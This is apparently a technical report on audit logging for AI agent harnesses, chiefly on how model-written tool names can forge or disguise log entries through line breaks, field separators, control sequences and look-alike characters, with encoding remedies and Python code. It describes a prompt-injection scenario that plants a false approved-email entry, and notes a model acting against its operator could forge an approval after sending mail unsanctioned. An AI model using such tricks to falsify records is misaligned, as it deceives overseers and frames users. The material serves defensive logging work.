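| System | Test | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three coding tasks, three runs each with and without monitoring | 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% |
| AgentSpy | Twelve comparisons, ten runs each with and without monitoring | No significant difference |
| Agent-Warden | Fixed sequence of program starts and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 3.5% |

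AgentSight's abstract gives an overhead of less than 3%, which is true of the average (2.9%) but not of two of the three tasks. Three runs are also very few, because the time an agent takes on the same task varies. In eight of AgentSpy's twelve comparisons, the median run was faster with monitoring on, which can only be chance. Bühler and colleagues calculate that they would have needed between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition to detect differences as small as those they saw. Agent-Warden's figures are more precise because its test repeats the same operations every time, but that test doesn't include waiting for a model. It seems reasonable to expect a slowdown of a few per cent. Storage, which these figures don't include, may be a larger burden.

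### Matching records from two places

The harness can send a correlation identifier with each call to a gateway or tool server. When it sends Alice's email, it attaches the `call_id`, `c-2`, and the gateway stores that value in its own record. The investigator can then look up each entry from either log in the other.

The receiving side should also create its own identifier, because it can't rely on every client to send unique values. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for giving agents access to tools, requires an event identifier from the server and makes the client's identifier optional. The client's identifier should also be required if anyone is going to compare the logs. Entries may not match one to one, since a retried email would appear twice at the gateway under `c-2`.

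Entries without a partner deserve the most attention.

| Entry appears only in | Ordinary explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's log | The request never arrived, or the gateway lost its record | The call bypassed the gateway, or the harness's entry is false |
| The gateway's log | The harness lost its record, or another program used the same account | A script used the credentials directly, or someone deleted the harness's entry |

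*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares the steps an agent reports with the calls that separate software intercepts, and treats unmatched entries as signs of "hidden or fabricated actions". That inference is too strong as a general rule, because a crash or a full disk can produce the same mismatch. An unmatched entry is a reason to check a third record, such as the mail server's log.

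*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show why these identifiers matter. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, then compares the agent's log with those of the mail gateway and the server that issues permissions. One email appears in all three logs with the same recipient and attachment, so it passes. For another, the agent logged that the user clicked "confirm", but the permission server has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim.

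A third email has no correlation identifier, and the permission server has lost its log for that hour, so the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved the email. The gateway also delivered a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log. The gateway did not record which program sent it, so the auditor can't tell whether it came from the agent.

Comparing two logs helps most when they are unlikely to fail together. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, deleted calls from recorded runs and compared the remaining calls with a second record made as each tool finished. Both records came from the same process, so a crash or an intruder could have damaged both at once. A harness log and a gateway log on separate machines would be a better pair.

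### A cluster log that could not identify the agent

Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes a company that relied on a tool-side log it hadn't set up for agents. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, and programs change the cluster by sending requests to its API server. Kubo's team suspected that an AI agent had made an unintended change, but the API server's audit log showed only which service account (an account meant for programs) had made a call and when.

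The team identified two causes. The log left out the content of requests, so it could show that someone had updated a setting but not the new value. Several agent tasks also shared one service account or access token, so all their requests appeared under the same name.

Kubernetes' *Auditing* documentation mostly supports this account. It lists four levels of detail. `None` records nothing, and `Metadata` records the account, time, resource and type of action. `Request` adds the content of the request, and `RequestResponse` also adds the reply. Kubo's log fits the `Metadata` level, which the team says is close to the default in many clusters. That may be true of ready-made installations, but Kubernetes itself records no audit events unless an administrator supplies a policy file, so a company that assumes the default is `Metadata` could end up with an empty log.

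*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, which is whether an action appears in the record at all, from fidelity, which is whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct the action. Kubo's log covered the agent's call but had too little fidelity to explain it.

Administrators can record the missing content by raising the level to `Request` for changes that matter. They should not do this for everything, and the sample policy in the documentation keeps passwords and other secrets at `Metadata`. Fixing the shared account problem requires giving each agent, or preferably each run, its own account. Old entries will stay ambiguous because nobody can add the missing identity afterwards.

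Kubo's team also complained that the log did not show what the agent was trying to accomplish. No Kubernetes setting would change that, because the API server never receives the user's conversation with the agent. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, every request gets a unique audit identifier. If the harness saved it with its own record of the call, an investigator could trace the change in the cluster back to the conversation that led to it.

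### When the log cannot be written

Disks fill up and network connections break, so sooner or later the harness will be unable to record a call. It can then run the call anyway or refuse it.

Kubernetes lets administrators choose whether API responses wait for audit logging. In `batch` mode, the API server buffers audit events in memory to send later, and drops new events when the buffer is full. The default buffer for a remote log holds 10,000 events. At 200 events a second, the rate in one of the documentation's examples, the buffer would fill in 50 seconds if the remote log stopped responding. In `blocking` mode, every response waits until the server has processed the audit event. The `blocking-strict` mode also rejects a request if the server can't record its arrival.

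The `blocking-strict` mode is easy to defeat by accident. The sample policy in the same documentation skips the record of a request's arrival. Under that policy, the mode would presumably never refuse a request, because there would be no arrival record that could fail to be written.

Suppose the log for Alice's assistant works 99.9% of the time, so it fails for about 43 minutes a month. If the harness lets calls through while the log is down, the assistant stays available, but nobody can reconstruct what it did in that time. An attacker can also cause the failure deliberately, for example by flooding the log until the disk is full before sending out files. If the harness refuses calls instead, Alice loses the assistant during the failure, perhaps halfway through a task, and anyone who can break the log can shut down the agent. For an agent that controls a cooling system, a refused call could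 do more damage than an unrecorded one.

Whether to refuse calls while the main log is down can differ from tool to tool. Refusal seems right for emails, payments, shell commands and anything else that changes or sends data, unless delay is dangerous. Simple file reads could continue, as long as the harness counts them and later writes an entry stating when the gap began and how many calls it let through. The choice would come up less often if the harness saved records to a local disk that the agent can't write to, then forwarded them when the main log returned.

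The harness can refuse a call only before the tool runs. If the log fails while the mail server is delivering Alice's message, Bob still gets the minutes, but the outcome isn't recorded. The harness can then only keep the result locally, retry the write, and refuse the next call until the write succeeds.

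## How can a tool name written by a model forge a log entry?

A log that records every call can still contain a forged entry if the harness writes the model's text into it unencoded. Most developers would be careful with the body of an email but are more likely to overlook the tool's name, because in a normal run it is one of a few short words they chose themselves.

### How the name reaches the harness

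The model generates the tool name that the harness receives as text. According to OpenAI's guide to harmony, the output format of its open gpt-oss models, each message begins with a header, and a special marker separates the header from the content. To call a tool, the model writes `to=` and the tool's name in the header, for example `to=functions.send_email`, and puts the arguments in the content. A parser then takes what follows `to=` in the header and removes the `functions.` prefix.

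If the model makes a small mistake in the header, the parser may split it in the wrong place. *Sanitize malformed tool call recipients in Harmony parser* (eous, 2026) describes a case with some gpt-oss models on vLLM. After the name `bash`, the model should have written a space and a marker for the type of data. Sometimes it left out the space and wrote a different marker and the word "commentary". The parser then read `bash`, the marker and "commentary" together as the tool name.

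The proposed fix strips the surplus text and is still listed as open. vLLM's later parser code removes everything from the data-type marker onward but does not do the same for the marker eous reported. The separate library that splits the header may now handle that case.

Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, writes the tool's name as part of a call identifier such as `functions.search:2`. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging this model, the parser took the text between the dot and the colon as the name. When the model wrote only `search:2`, the parser found no dot, raised an error and discarded the call. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model tends to imitate the identifiers of earlier calls in the conversation, and those identifiers may come from a system that uses a different format.

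Both parsers happen to limit what a name can contain. A parser that stops at a colon keeps a time such as 09:14 out of the name, and one that stops at a space probably keeps out line breaks too. Formats that put a JSON object between tags don't have these limits. The name in these formats is a JSON string, so the model can write `\n` in it, which the parser decodes into a real line break.

### Names that nobody declared

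Some providers allow only letters, digits and a few other characters in tool names. They can enforce this rule on the list of tools that the developer sends without enforcing it on the names that the model writes.

For gpt-oss, vLLM's code treats any non-empty text after the `functions.` prefix as a function call. If the model leaves out the prefix, the code for the Responses interface compares the name with the declared tools, while the code for Chat Completions accepts almost any name. In either case, according to vLLM's manual, the application is responsible for handling the call, so the harness may be the first program to check whether the tool exists.

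Models sometimes call tools that don't exist. After the fixes to Kimi K2's prompts, vLLM's author ran a test of 4,000 requests. The model attempted 1,325 tool calls, and 318 of them failed validation (the text of the post gives 316). Some of the failed calls were for tools such as `img_gen` that had appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't offered in the current request. The post doesn't give the number of such calls.

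These mistakes produce odd names, but they are unlikely to produce a convincing log entry by chance. The most obvious way to forge one deliberately is prompt injection. An attacker can plant an instruction in a file, an email or a web page that tells the assistant to call a tool whose name contains the fake entry. The model may well ignore the instruction, but the attacker can usually plant more files and try again.

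A third-party tool server can forge an entry more easily because it supplies the names and descriptions of its tools. It can put the hostile text directly into a tool's name or use the description to ask the model to write it. A model acting against its operator could forge an entry without outside help. For example, after sending an email without permission, it could call a made-up tool whose name contained a false approval.

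### What constrained decoding rules out

A language model generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. With constrained decoding, the software that runs the model excludes all tokens that would break a grammar, then picks from the rest. If the grammar allows only `read_file` and `send_email` as tool names, the model cannot write any other name, even if its input contains a planted instruction to do so.

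Moonshot does this in its own service with a component called the Enforcer. In vLLM's comparison, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls with no validation errors. The Enforcer may be only part of the reason, because the service also rewrites the identifiers of earlier calls into the format the model expects.

Other set-ups apply the method only in some modes. In automatic mode, vLLM uses it only if developers set the `strict` field on at least one tool and the parser supports the feature. According to the manual, vLLM then constrains the arguments, but the manual doesn't mention the tool's name. An office assistant normally runs in automatic mode because it often has to answer Alice without calling a tool.

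Developers may also turn the constraint off because it causes failures. *tool_choice*, a user's report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes how requiring a tool call from the model GLM-5.2 made vLLM 0.24.0 return errors or hang. The model apparently kept generating a special marker that the grammar did not allow. One workaround was to return to automatic mode.

Even a perfectly enforced grammar leaves the content of most argument values unrestricted. A grammar that requires a path to be a string will usually accept any string, and the `body` argument must allow line breaks for the assistant to write a decent email. The grammar doesn't protect against a hostile tool server either, because the software takes the permitted names from the list of tools, which includes any names the server declared.

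### The "unknown tool" message

Suppose the harness for Alice's assistant checks the name before it runs anything, as it should:

```python
if name in tools:
    details = run(name, arguments)
    log.info(f"{session} {user} completed {name} {details}")
else:
    log.error(f"{session} {user} unknown tool: {name}")
```

A name that passes the check is identical to `read_file` or `send_email`, so the first message can contain only one of those two names. The code writes any other string in full to the second message. The check therefore stops a made-up tool from running, but every hostile name still ends up in the log. OpenAI's sample code, with its "Unknown function:" error, follows the same pattern.

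A developer could easily miss this. The first message appears hundreds of times during testing, always with a harmless name. The second may never appear, or only with a misspelling such as `readfile`. The developer may also reasonably believe that the check has dealt with bad names, but it only stops them from running a tool and doesn't keep them out of the log.

The first message is safe only if the developers wrote the `tools` list themselves. If the list includes names from a vendor's server, a hostile name can pass the check. If the harness also logs "model requested" and the name before the check, that third message can contain a hostile name too.

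The name is only one of the model-derived strings that reach a log. Others usually arrive in error messages as well:

| String | Message that might contain it |
|---|---|
| Argument name | "unexpected argument: ..." |
| Argument value, such as a file path | "file not found: ..." |
| Call identifier | "no result for call ..." |
| Output that the parser could not read | "invalid JSON: ..." |
| Error text from a tool that repeats its input | "mail server replied: ..." |

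Software often generates call identifiers. For example, vLLM's parser for gpt-oss generates a random identifier for each call. But Kimi K2 writes its own, so a harness that logs the identifier unencoded is again logging the model's text.

The gpt-oss parser also shows why error messages are so vulnerable to forged log entries. When it processes a complete response, it decodes and re-encodes the JSON arguments, which turns any line break inside a value back into the two characters `\n`. If the arguments aren't valid JSON, the parser passes on the model's text unchanged. Malformed arguments are therefore the most likely to contain real line breaks, and they are also the ones a developer would most want to see in an error message.

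### A forged email in session s-17

Suppose the company keeps only a plain-text log, with one line per event, and requires Alice to approve every email. At 09:14 she approves the message to Bob. A few minutes later she asks for a comparison with earlier meetings, and the assistant reads a file in which somebody has planted an instruction. The model follows the instruction and requests a tool whose name consists of `find_notes`, a line break, and a complete line in the log's format.

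The harness finds no such tool, refuses the call and logs the name. Someone who opens the log sees this:

```text
09:13:58 INFO  s-17 alice completed read_file minutes/2026-10-05.txt
09:14:07 INFO  s-17 alice completed send_email to bob@example.com, approved by alice
09:22:29 INFO  s-17 alice completed read_file minutes/2026-09-28.txt
09:22:31 ERROR s-17 alice unknown tool: find_notes
09:22:31 INFO  s-17 alice completed send_email to press@example.org, approved by alice
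09:23:10 INFO  s-17 alice completed read_file minutes/2026-09-21.txt
```

The fifth line is the second half of the tool's name. The assistant sent no email to the press, and Alice didn't approve one, but the log now contains evidence that she leaked the minutes. The harness wrote the fourth and fifth lines as a single message, but the file doesn't show this because a line break from the model is the same character as the one the harness puts after each message.

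This is an old problem. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. MITRE's *CWE-117* describes log forging with a web application that expects a whole number from the user. If the input is not a number, the application logs it in an error message. A user who types "twenty-one" produces one harmless line. An attacker who adds line breaks and some further text can produce this:

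```text
INFO: Failed to parse val=twenty-one
INFO: User logged out=badguy
```

No user called "badguy" logged out. As with the unknown tool, the program logs the value as text only after the check has failed, so a valid number could not have forged an entry.

According to MITRE, attackers can use forged entries to cover their tracks, distort statistics or implicate somebody else, as in Alice's case. If a program reads the log, a badly formed entry may make the whole file unusable, and text written to exploit a flaw in that program could run as code. In s-17, a script that counts emails per user would count two for Alice, and a compliance report based on the script would repeat the error without anyone having read the log.

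A forged line must match the log's format, contain the correct session and user, and have a time that fits between those of the lines around it. An attacker who planted the file last week can't know that Alice's session will be s-17. But many harnesses are open source, so their formats are public, and some put the user's name and the current time into the prompt. A coding agent with a shell can often read the log and copy its last line. Alice's assistant can use `read_file` to read her files but not the log, so it would have to guess the session identifier if the harness doesn't put it in the prompt.

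An investigator may also be able to catch the forgery. If every line carried a sequence number, the harness would not have assigned one to the forged line. A forger who guessed the next number correctly would create a duplicate when the harness wrote its next real entry. The mail server's log would help even more, because it would have no record of a message to `press@example.org`.

The unknown tool on the line before is a weaker clue. Kimi K2's calls to `img_gen` suggest that models often produce this error innocently, and someone who sees it every day will stop paying attention to it. If the harness's log is the only record, a reader can't detect the forgery from the forged line itself, because the harness would have written the same characters for a real email.

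### Known cases of forged entries

Log forging affects all kinds of software. GCVE's *CWE-117*, a list in a public vulnerability database, has 241 entries. One, from 2021, is a flaw in the database program MongoDB that let specially written commands add fake entries to the server's log or split real ones.

NVD's *CVE-2026-6494* (2026), a record in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a more recent flaw in software made for AI agents, Red Hat's AAP MCP server. The server wrote a parameter called `toolsetroute` to its log without encoding it, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could hide real log entries and insert false ones without logging in. According to the record, an operator who believed a forged entry might run a dangerous command or open a malicious web address.

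In that case the text came from a person attacking the server directly. Text from a model can cause the same damage if a program logs it in the same way. CWE-117 defines the flaw in terms of "external input". For logging purposes a model's response is external, because anyone whose text the model reads may have influenced it. Developers who build a harness may overlook the danger because they don't think of their own model's response as external.

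### Other ways to falsify a record

A line break is the simplest way to forge an entry, but other characters can also make a record misleading. Some change the structure of the file, while others change only how it looks on screen.

| What the name contains | What it changes | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | File | A false entry appears |
| Field separator | File | A real entry gains a false field, or its values move to the wrong columns |
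| Quotation mark, in JSON built by hand | File | One record contains two values for the same key |
| Very many characters | File | Later fields disappear |
| Terminal control sequence | Display | One line covers another |
| Characters that reverse or hide text | Display | A name looks like a different name |

Field separators are the characters, such as spaces, commas or tabs, that mark where one value ends and the next begins. If a log uses spaces between values, a model can add a false field to an entry by writing a tool name that contains a space followed by that field. For example, the entry for a refused call could also show Alice's approval, and a search for missing approvals would skip that call. The forgery adds no lines to the log, so counting the entries wouldn't reveal it.

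A proper JSON serialiser, the code that turns values into JSON, normally prevents this by escaping the characters that could end a string early. But some developers build each record by pasting values between quotation marks. A quotation mark in the name then closes the string, and the rest of the name can add a second `decision` field that contradicts the first. The JSON standard recommends unique keys but does not specify how programs should handle duplicates. Many programs keep the last value, some keep the first, and others report an error, so two investigators could run the same search with different software and disagree about whether the harness had refused the call.

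A serialiser may also contain bugs. CIRCL's *CWE-117*, another public list of vulnerabilities, includes a 2025 flaw in Apache Log4cxx, a C++ logging library whose JSON format failed to escape some characters. The project rated the flaw as moderate, but with a flaw like this, a harness can write JSON through a standard library and still produce records that other programs misread.

A very long name can corrupt a log entry without using any special characters. Many logging systems truncate entries that exceed a length limit. If the tool's name comes before the policy decision and the outcome, a name that fills the available space pushes both out of the record. In a JSON log, the truncated entry also lacks its closing brackets, so a strict parser may discard it entirely. Some systems instead split a long entry into several lines, so text from the middle of the name can end up at the start of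 a line. Truncation and splitting can both happen by accident, for example when a model gets stuck repeating a word.

An attacker can also use characters that are invisible or that change the direction of the text. Scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and computers have special characters for mixing them with English. An attacker can put these characters in a file name to make its ending appear in the middle, so that a program looks like a text document. Invisible characters can make two different names look the same. If a log contained an ordinary `send_email` and one with an invisible character, a reader would see two calls to the same tool, but an exact search for the ordinary name would find only one.

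### Text that rewrites the screen

Terminals, the text windows in which many engineers read logs, treat certain character sequences as commands, such as to change the colour of the text, move the cursor or clear the screen. If a tool's name contains one of these sequences and the log stores it unencoded, the terminal may carry out the command when somebody displays the log. The file still contains every entry, but the reader may see something different on the screen.

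A flaw in Inspektor Gadget shows how this can hide evidence. NVD's *CVE-2026-25996* describes Inspektor Gadget as a set of tools that observes Linux machines and Kubernetes clusters through eBPF. An agent without administrator rights normally can't alter Inspektor Gadget's records, but the default interactive display printed file names and other text without removing control sequences.

GCVE's *CWE-150* reproduces the advisory, which includes a demonstration. A program in a monitored container opens the file where Linux keeps its password hashes, and Inspektor Gadget displays this correctly. The program then opens a second file, with a name chosen to overwrite part of the earlier line when the terminal displays it. The operator now sees the name of a harmless settings file instead of the password file's name.

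The program only chose a file name, without interfering with the monitor or its data, and an agent with a shell could do the same. The tool's JSON output already neutralised control sequences, so an operator who used that mode would have seen the true name. The developers fixed the default display in version 0.49.1. They rated the flaw moderate and noted that on some terminals an attacker might also write to the clipboard or perhaps run code.

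The same list includes a case from the harness of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. OpenClaw took tool titles from an outside source, showed them to the user in approval prompts, and wrote them to a permission log. Until a fix in March 2026, a title could contain control sequences that changed how the terminal displayed both the prompts and the log. If Alice had approved a call because of a false title, an investigator who later displayed the log might see the same false title and conclude that she knew what she was approving.

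Such attacks date back to at least 1994, according to *CWE-150*, MITRE's catalogue entry for control sequences. The entry describes several old cases in which programs failed to filter these sequences from log files, and notes that language models have revived interest in the subject. On 30 April 2026, MITRE added guidance on models to the entry, following a suggestion by Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA.

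The new material includes a hypothetical example in which an attacker gets text containing control sequences into a model's training data. The model later reproduces the sequences, and the user's terminal acts on them. The attacker would not need access to anything the agent reads during the run. The entry links this example to a documented case in which a terminal could leak information by contacting an address that an attacker controlled.

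MITRE recommends removing or neutralising control sequences in a model's output before it reaches a terminal, and rates this as highly effective. It also suggests keeping the sequences out of the model's token vocabulary during training, but rates this as having limited effect because a model might still assemble a sequence from several smaller tokens. A company that buys access to a model can't change the model's vocabulary, but it can filter the output in its own harness.

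The first recommendation protects terminals but is not enough for logs. It would allow printable characters and some white space, such as the carriage return and the newline. This makes sense for a chat program, whose answers need paragraphs. But the newline is the only special character in the forged email to the press, and on many terminals a lone carriage return moves the cursor back to the start of the line, where the next characters overwrite what was there. MITRE advises developers to be deliberate about what they allow. They should allow neither character in a tool name written to a plain-text log.

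## How should model-derived strings be encoded before they are logged?

Keeping line breaks out of the log would have stopped the forged email to the press, but the harness still has to record that the model requested a tool with a line break in its name. The harness therefore needs to encode the name so that it cannot affect the rest of the log and an investigator can recover the original.

### Inert and reversible

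A safe encoding is inert, meaning its output contains no character that the log uses as structure, and reversible, meaning different inputs always give different outputs.

If the encoding is inert, the model cannot add or remove entries. In the plain-text log from session s-17, a line break ends each entry. The harness writes each entry as fixed words and encoded values, followed by one line break. The developers chose fixed words without line breaks, and the inert encoding keeps line breaks out of the values. Each write therefore adds exactly one line break, so after *n* writes the file has *n* entries, whatever the model wrote.

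A reversible encoding never gives two different strings the same output, so an investigator who knows its rules can recover what the model wrote from the log.

Whether an encoding is inert depends on how the reader divides up the log. The log from s-17 separates values with spaces, so an encoding that leaves spaces alone can stop a string from adding entries but not from adding fields. Programs also differ in which characters they treat as line breaks. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in Types*, the `splitlines` method ends a line at any of ten characters. *Breaking up (lines) is hard to do* traces their origins. Some moved the paper in old teletypes, one helped convert text from IBM's character set, and Unicode introduced two, U+2028 and U+2029.

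In *Changing str.splitlines to match file readlines*, a Python developer describes software that broke because `splitlines` ends a line at characters such as the vertical tab, while `readlines` does not. A harness and the program that reads its log could also split lines at different characters, so encoding all ten characters that `splitlines` treats as line endings is safer.

### Why replacing the line break is not enough

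Replacing each line break with a backslash and the letter n protects the log from ordinary line breaks, but it isn't reversible. If the model asks to read the Windows path `C:\notes`, the log shows the same text as it would if the model had written `C:`, a line break and `otes`. An investigator might then mistake an ordinary file access for an attempted forgery.

The harness can avoid this by doubling every backslash before it replaces the line breaks:

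| What the model wrote | Replacement only | Backslashes doubled first |
|---|---|---|
| `C:`, line break, `otes` | `C:\notes` | `C:\notes` |
| `C:\notes` | `C:\notes` | `C:\\notes` |

A program decodes the last column from left to right. It replaces each pair of backslashes with one backslash, and each backslash followed by an n with a line break. It leaves every other character unchanged, so the text can be decoded in only one way.

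The harness should double backslashes before it replaces line breaks. Otherwise, it also doubles the backslashes it added when replacing the line breaks, and both names in the table become `C:\\notes`.

### The forged name in seven encodings

The hostile name from s-17 consists of `find_notes`, a line break and the 86-character false entry, for a total of 97 characters. Python's built-in functions `repr` and `ascii` return a printable version of a value. Its `json` module writes JSON either in ASCII only (basic English letters, digits and punctuation) or with non-ASCII characters left as they are. Here is the result of each method.

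```text
Deleting line breaks and carriage returns:
find_notes09:22:31 INFO  s-17 alice completed send_email to press@example.org, approved by alice

Replacing the line break with \n:
find_notes\n09:22:31 INFO  s-17 alice completed send_email to press@example.org, approved by alice

Python's repr, and Python's ascii:
'find_notes\n09:22:31 INFO  s-17 alice completed send_email to press@example.org, approved by alice'

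JSON in ASCII only, and JSON with other characters allowed:
"find_notes\n09:22:31 INFO  s-17 alice completed send_email to press@example.org, approved by alice"

Hexadecimal, as in the Linux audit system:
66696E645F6E6F7465730A30393A32323A333120494E464F2020732D313720616C69636520636F6D706C657465642073656E645F656D61696C20746F207072657373406578616D706C652E6F72672C20617070726F76656420627920616C696365
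```

Each of these methods puts the name on one line, so any of them would have kept the false entry out of the log. But the name is a weak test because its only unusual character is the line break.

A harder test is a string of four characters: the line separator U+2028, the control character U+009B, the character U+202E, which reverses the direction of text, and the Cyrillic letter а, which looks like a Latin a. Some terminals treat U+009B as the start of a command. Deletion, simple replacement and JSON with other characters allowed leave all four unchanged. The other methods give:

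```text
repr                 '\u2028\x9b\u202eа'
ascii                '\u2028\x9b\u202e\u0430'
JSON in ASCII only   "\u2028\u009b\u202e\u0430"
Linux audit          E280A8C29BE280AED0B0
```

The table below lists what each method does with these kinds of character. "Raw" means that the character reaches the log unchanged.

| Method | Line break | U+2028 and U+2029 | U+0080 to U+009F | Direction-changing characters | Look-alike letters | Reversible? |
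|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removed | Raw | Raw | Raw | Raw | No |
| Simple replacement | Encoded | Raw | Raw | Raw | Raw | No |
| `repr` | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Raw | Yes |
| `ascii` | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Yes |
| JSON, other characters allowed | Encoded | Raw | Raw | Raw | Raw | Yes |
| JSON in ASCII only | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Yes, for valid Unicode |
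| Linux audit | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Yes |

These results match the Python documentation, which specifies that `repr` encodes every character that Unicode classes as a separator or as "other", except the ordinary space. These classes include all the control and direction-changing characters. `repr` leaves letters, marks, numbers, punctuation and symbols unencoded, including the Cyrillic а and the Hangul filler, which looks blank but counts as a letter. According to the same documentation, `ascii` takes the output of `repr` and also encodes every non-ASCII character.

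Python Cheatsheet's *Python repr() built-in function* reproduces the official description of `repr`, which tries to return text that Python can turn back into the same value. This works for strings, but any class can define its own `repr`. If a tool raises an error, the harness should therefore encode the error's text rather than rely on the `repr` of the error object.

According to the Python documentation's *json* page, the module writes only printable ASCII by default, and with `ensure_ascii=False` it encodes only the quotation mark, the backslash and the characters U+0000 to U+001F. Developers often choose `ensure_ascii=False` to keep names in other alphabets readable, but it leaves three of the ten line-ending characters unencoded (U+0085, U+2028 and U+2029).

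If a model puts U+2028 in a tool name and the program that reads the log uses `splitlines`, the record splits into two pieces, neither of which is valid JSON. The model can't easily forge a complete record this way, because the encoder still puts a backslash before every quotation mark the model writes. But if the program skips lines it can't parse, the real record will be missing from its results.

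The default setting also has a small flaw. Unicode has special code points called surrogates, which JSON uses in pairs to represent characters such as emoji. Python can hold the two halves of a pair as separate characters, for example after a harness joins two separately decoded pieces of a streamed response. The module writes the two halves exactly as it writes the emoji, so a reader can't tell from the log which of them the original string contained. Valid Unicode text never contains separate halves, and this seems a much smaller problem than raw line separators.

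No encoding can help with look-alikes inside ASCII, such as `read_fi1e` with a digit one in place of the letter "l". The harness can catch those only by comparing the name with its list of tools.

### What Linux learned from file names

The Linux audit system records security events, including the names of files that programs open. Any program can choose a file name, much as a model can choose a tool name. In *AUDIT*, a change to the kernel's code, Woodhouse (2005) warned that such a string could contain "\n followed by fake audit log entries" and added a function that writes suspicious strings in hexadecimal.

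In a patch posted to the Linux kernel mailing list, Trmac (2008) gives the test for when the kernel encodes a string. If the string contains a double quotation mark, a byte below 0x21 or a byte above 0x7E, the kernel writes the whole string as hexadecimal digits. Otherwise it writes the string in quotation marks. A space is byte 0x20, so any string containing one is encoded, and a program can't use the space to start a false field. The quotation marks also make the encoding reversible. Without them, a file called `612062` would look the same as the hexadecimal form of `a b`.

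This method is very safe but hard to read. A file called `meeting notes.txt` becomes `6D656574696E67206E6F7465732E747874` because of a single space. A log search for "press@example.org" won't find the forged name from s-17 unless the search software decodes the hex.

Even this short test contained mistakes. Kari found that an earlier version missed the delete character, 0x7F, because of an off-by-one comparison, so a file name could look different on a terminal. The zero byte was also a problem because many programs treat it as the end of a string. Trmac proposed a patch that would log only the text before the first zero byte, but then names that differed only after that byte would look identical in the log. Paris's fix instead treats the zero byte as a control character, so the kernel logs the entire string in hexadecimal. Developers should use a well-tested encoder where they can, because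 a hand-written list of dangerous characters can easily miss one.

### Is it better to delete dangerous characters?

Many guides recommend deleting line breaks instead of encoding them. CodeQL documentation's *Log injection* describes a check for Rust programs, and its corrected example removes line breaks and carriage returns from a user name before logging it. Deletion takes one line of code and makes the result easy to read. A program that later decodes the log also can't restore a deleted line break, as it could an encoded one.

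Deleting control characters from an audit log, though, destroys evidence. If the model requests `send_email` with a line break after the underscore, the log reads "unknown tool: send_email". An investigator would conclude that the harness had failed to recognise one of its own tools, when it had correctly refused a strange request.

One example in a Java rule from SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and replaces any user name that contains unexpected characters with "unauthorized user". Ten different attacks would then produce ten identical entries. The rule's other example keeps line breaks but indents every line after the first, so a forged line can't start at the left margin. This works well for long error reports that people want to read, if every reader knows that an indented line belongs to the entry above. But a search that prints only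 matching lines would still show the forged line by itself.

Deletion is acceptable in a debugging log if the audit trail holds the encoded original. The audit trail itself should use ASCII-only JSON, which escapes all the line endings above so that none of them can start a new log line. Common software can decode it, and English text stays readable. Names in Greek or Arabic appear as escape codes in the file, but a viewer can convert them back for display.

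### A procedure for logging the tool's name

The harness should compare the tool name the model wrote with its list of known tools. If the name matches, the harness logs the name from the list. If it doesn't, the harness logs the model's string in a separate field, with its original length and a hash of the whole string.

```python
import hashlib
import json

KNOWN_TOOLS = ("read_file", "send_email")
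LIMIT = 200

def name_fields(name):
    for known in KNOWN_TOOLS:
        if name == known:
            return {"tool": known}
    data = name.encode("utf-8", "surrogatepass")
    return {"tool": None,
            "unknown_name": name[:LIMIT],
            "unknown_length": len(name),
            "unknown_sha256": hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()}

def write_record(log, fields):
    log.write(json.dumps(fields) + "\n")
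```

For the forged name, the harness writes this record on a single line (with the hash shortened here):

```json
{"session_id": "s-17", "user": "alice", "decision": "refused", "tool": null, "unknown_name": "find_notes\n09:22:31 INFO  s-17 alice completed send_email to press@example.org, approved by alice", "unknown_length": 97, "unknown_sha256": "..."}
```

A program that counts records whose `tool` is `send_email` will not count this one, because the false entry is only part of another field's value.

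Logging the tool's name from the list is safer than logging the model's string. The two are identical under an exact comparison, but developers sometimes loosen the comparison later, for example to ignore capitalization, and the model's string could then differ from the tool's real name.

If some tool names come from a vendor's server, the harness should check them when it loads the list. The Python guide from OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, has a suitable pattern, though it is meant for user names. The pattern accepts 1 to 64 characters, each an ASCII letter, digit, underscore, dot or hyphen. The guide's code still logs a rejected name, using `repr` to keep it on one line.

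Without the `surrogatepass` option, a model could stop the harness from recording the model's call. The model can write a name containing half of a surrogate pair in its JSON, and Python will accept it, but the standard conversion to bytes for the hash will raise an error. With `surrogatepass`, the conversion succeeds. The option also gives the two separate halves of an emoji a different hash from the emoji itself, so an investigator can distinguish names that look the same in JSON.

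### Truncate before encoding

The code shortens the name to 200 characters before `json.dumps` encodes it. Reversing these steps can corrupt the record. Suppose a name is 199 letters followed by a line break. A hand-written encoder turns the line break into `\n`, bringing the length to 201 characters, and cutting the result to 200 leaves a single backslash at the end. If the program then adds a closing quotation mark, a parser treats `\"` as a quotation mark inside the value and continues into the next field.

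A guide to fixing MITRE's CWE-117 in Python makes the mistake of truncating long strings after encoding them. Its main encoder is good, since it doubles backslashes and covers every control character. But its function for long strings cuts the encoded text at 200 characters and adds three dots, which may leave a partial escape sequence that can't be decoded. Python's own formatting can also truncate encoded text. According to the Python documentation, a length limit on `%r` applies to the output of `repr`, so `%.200r` can cut off the closing quotation mark.

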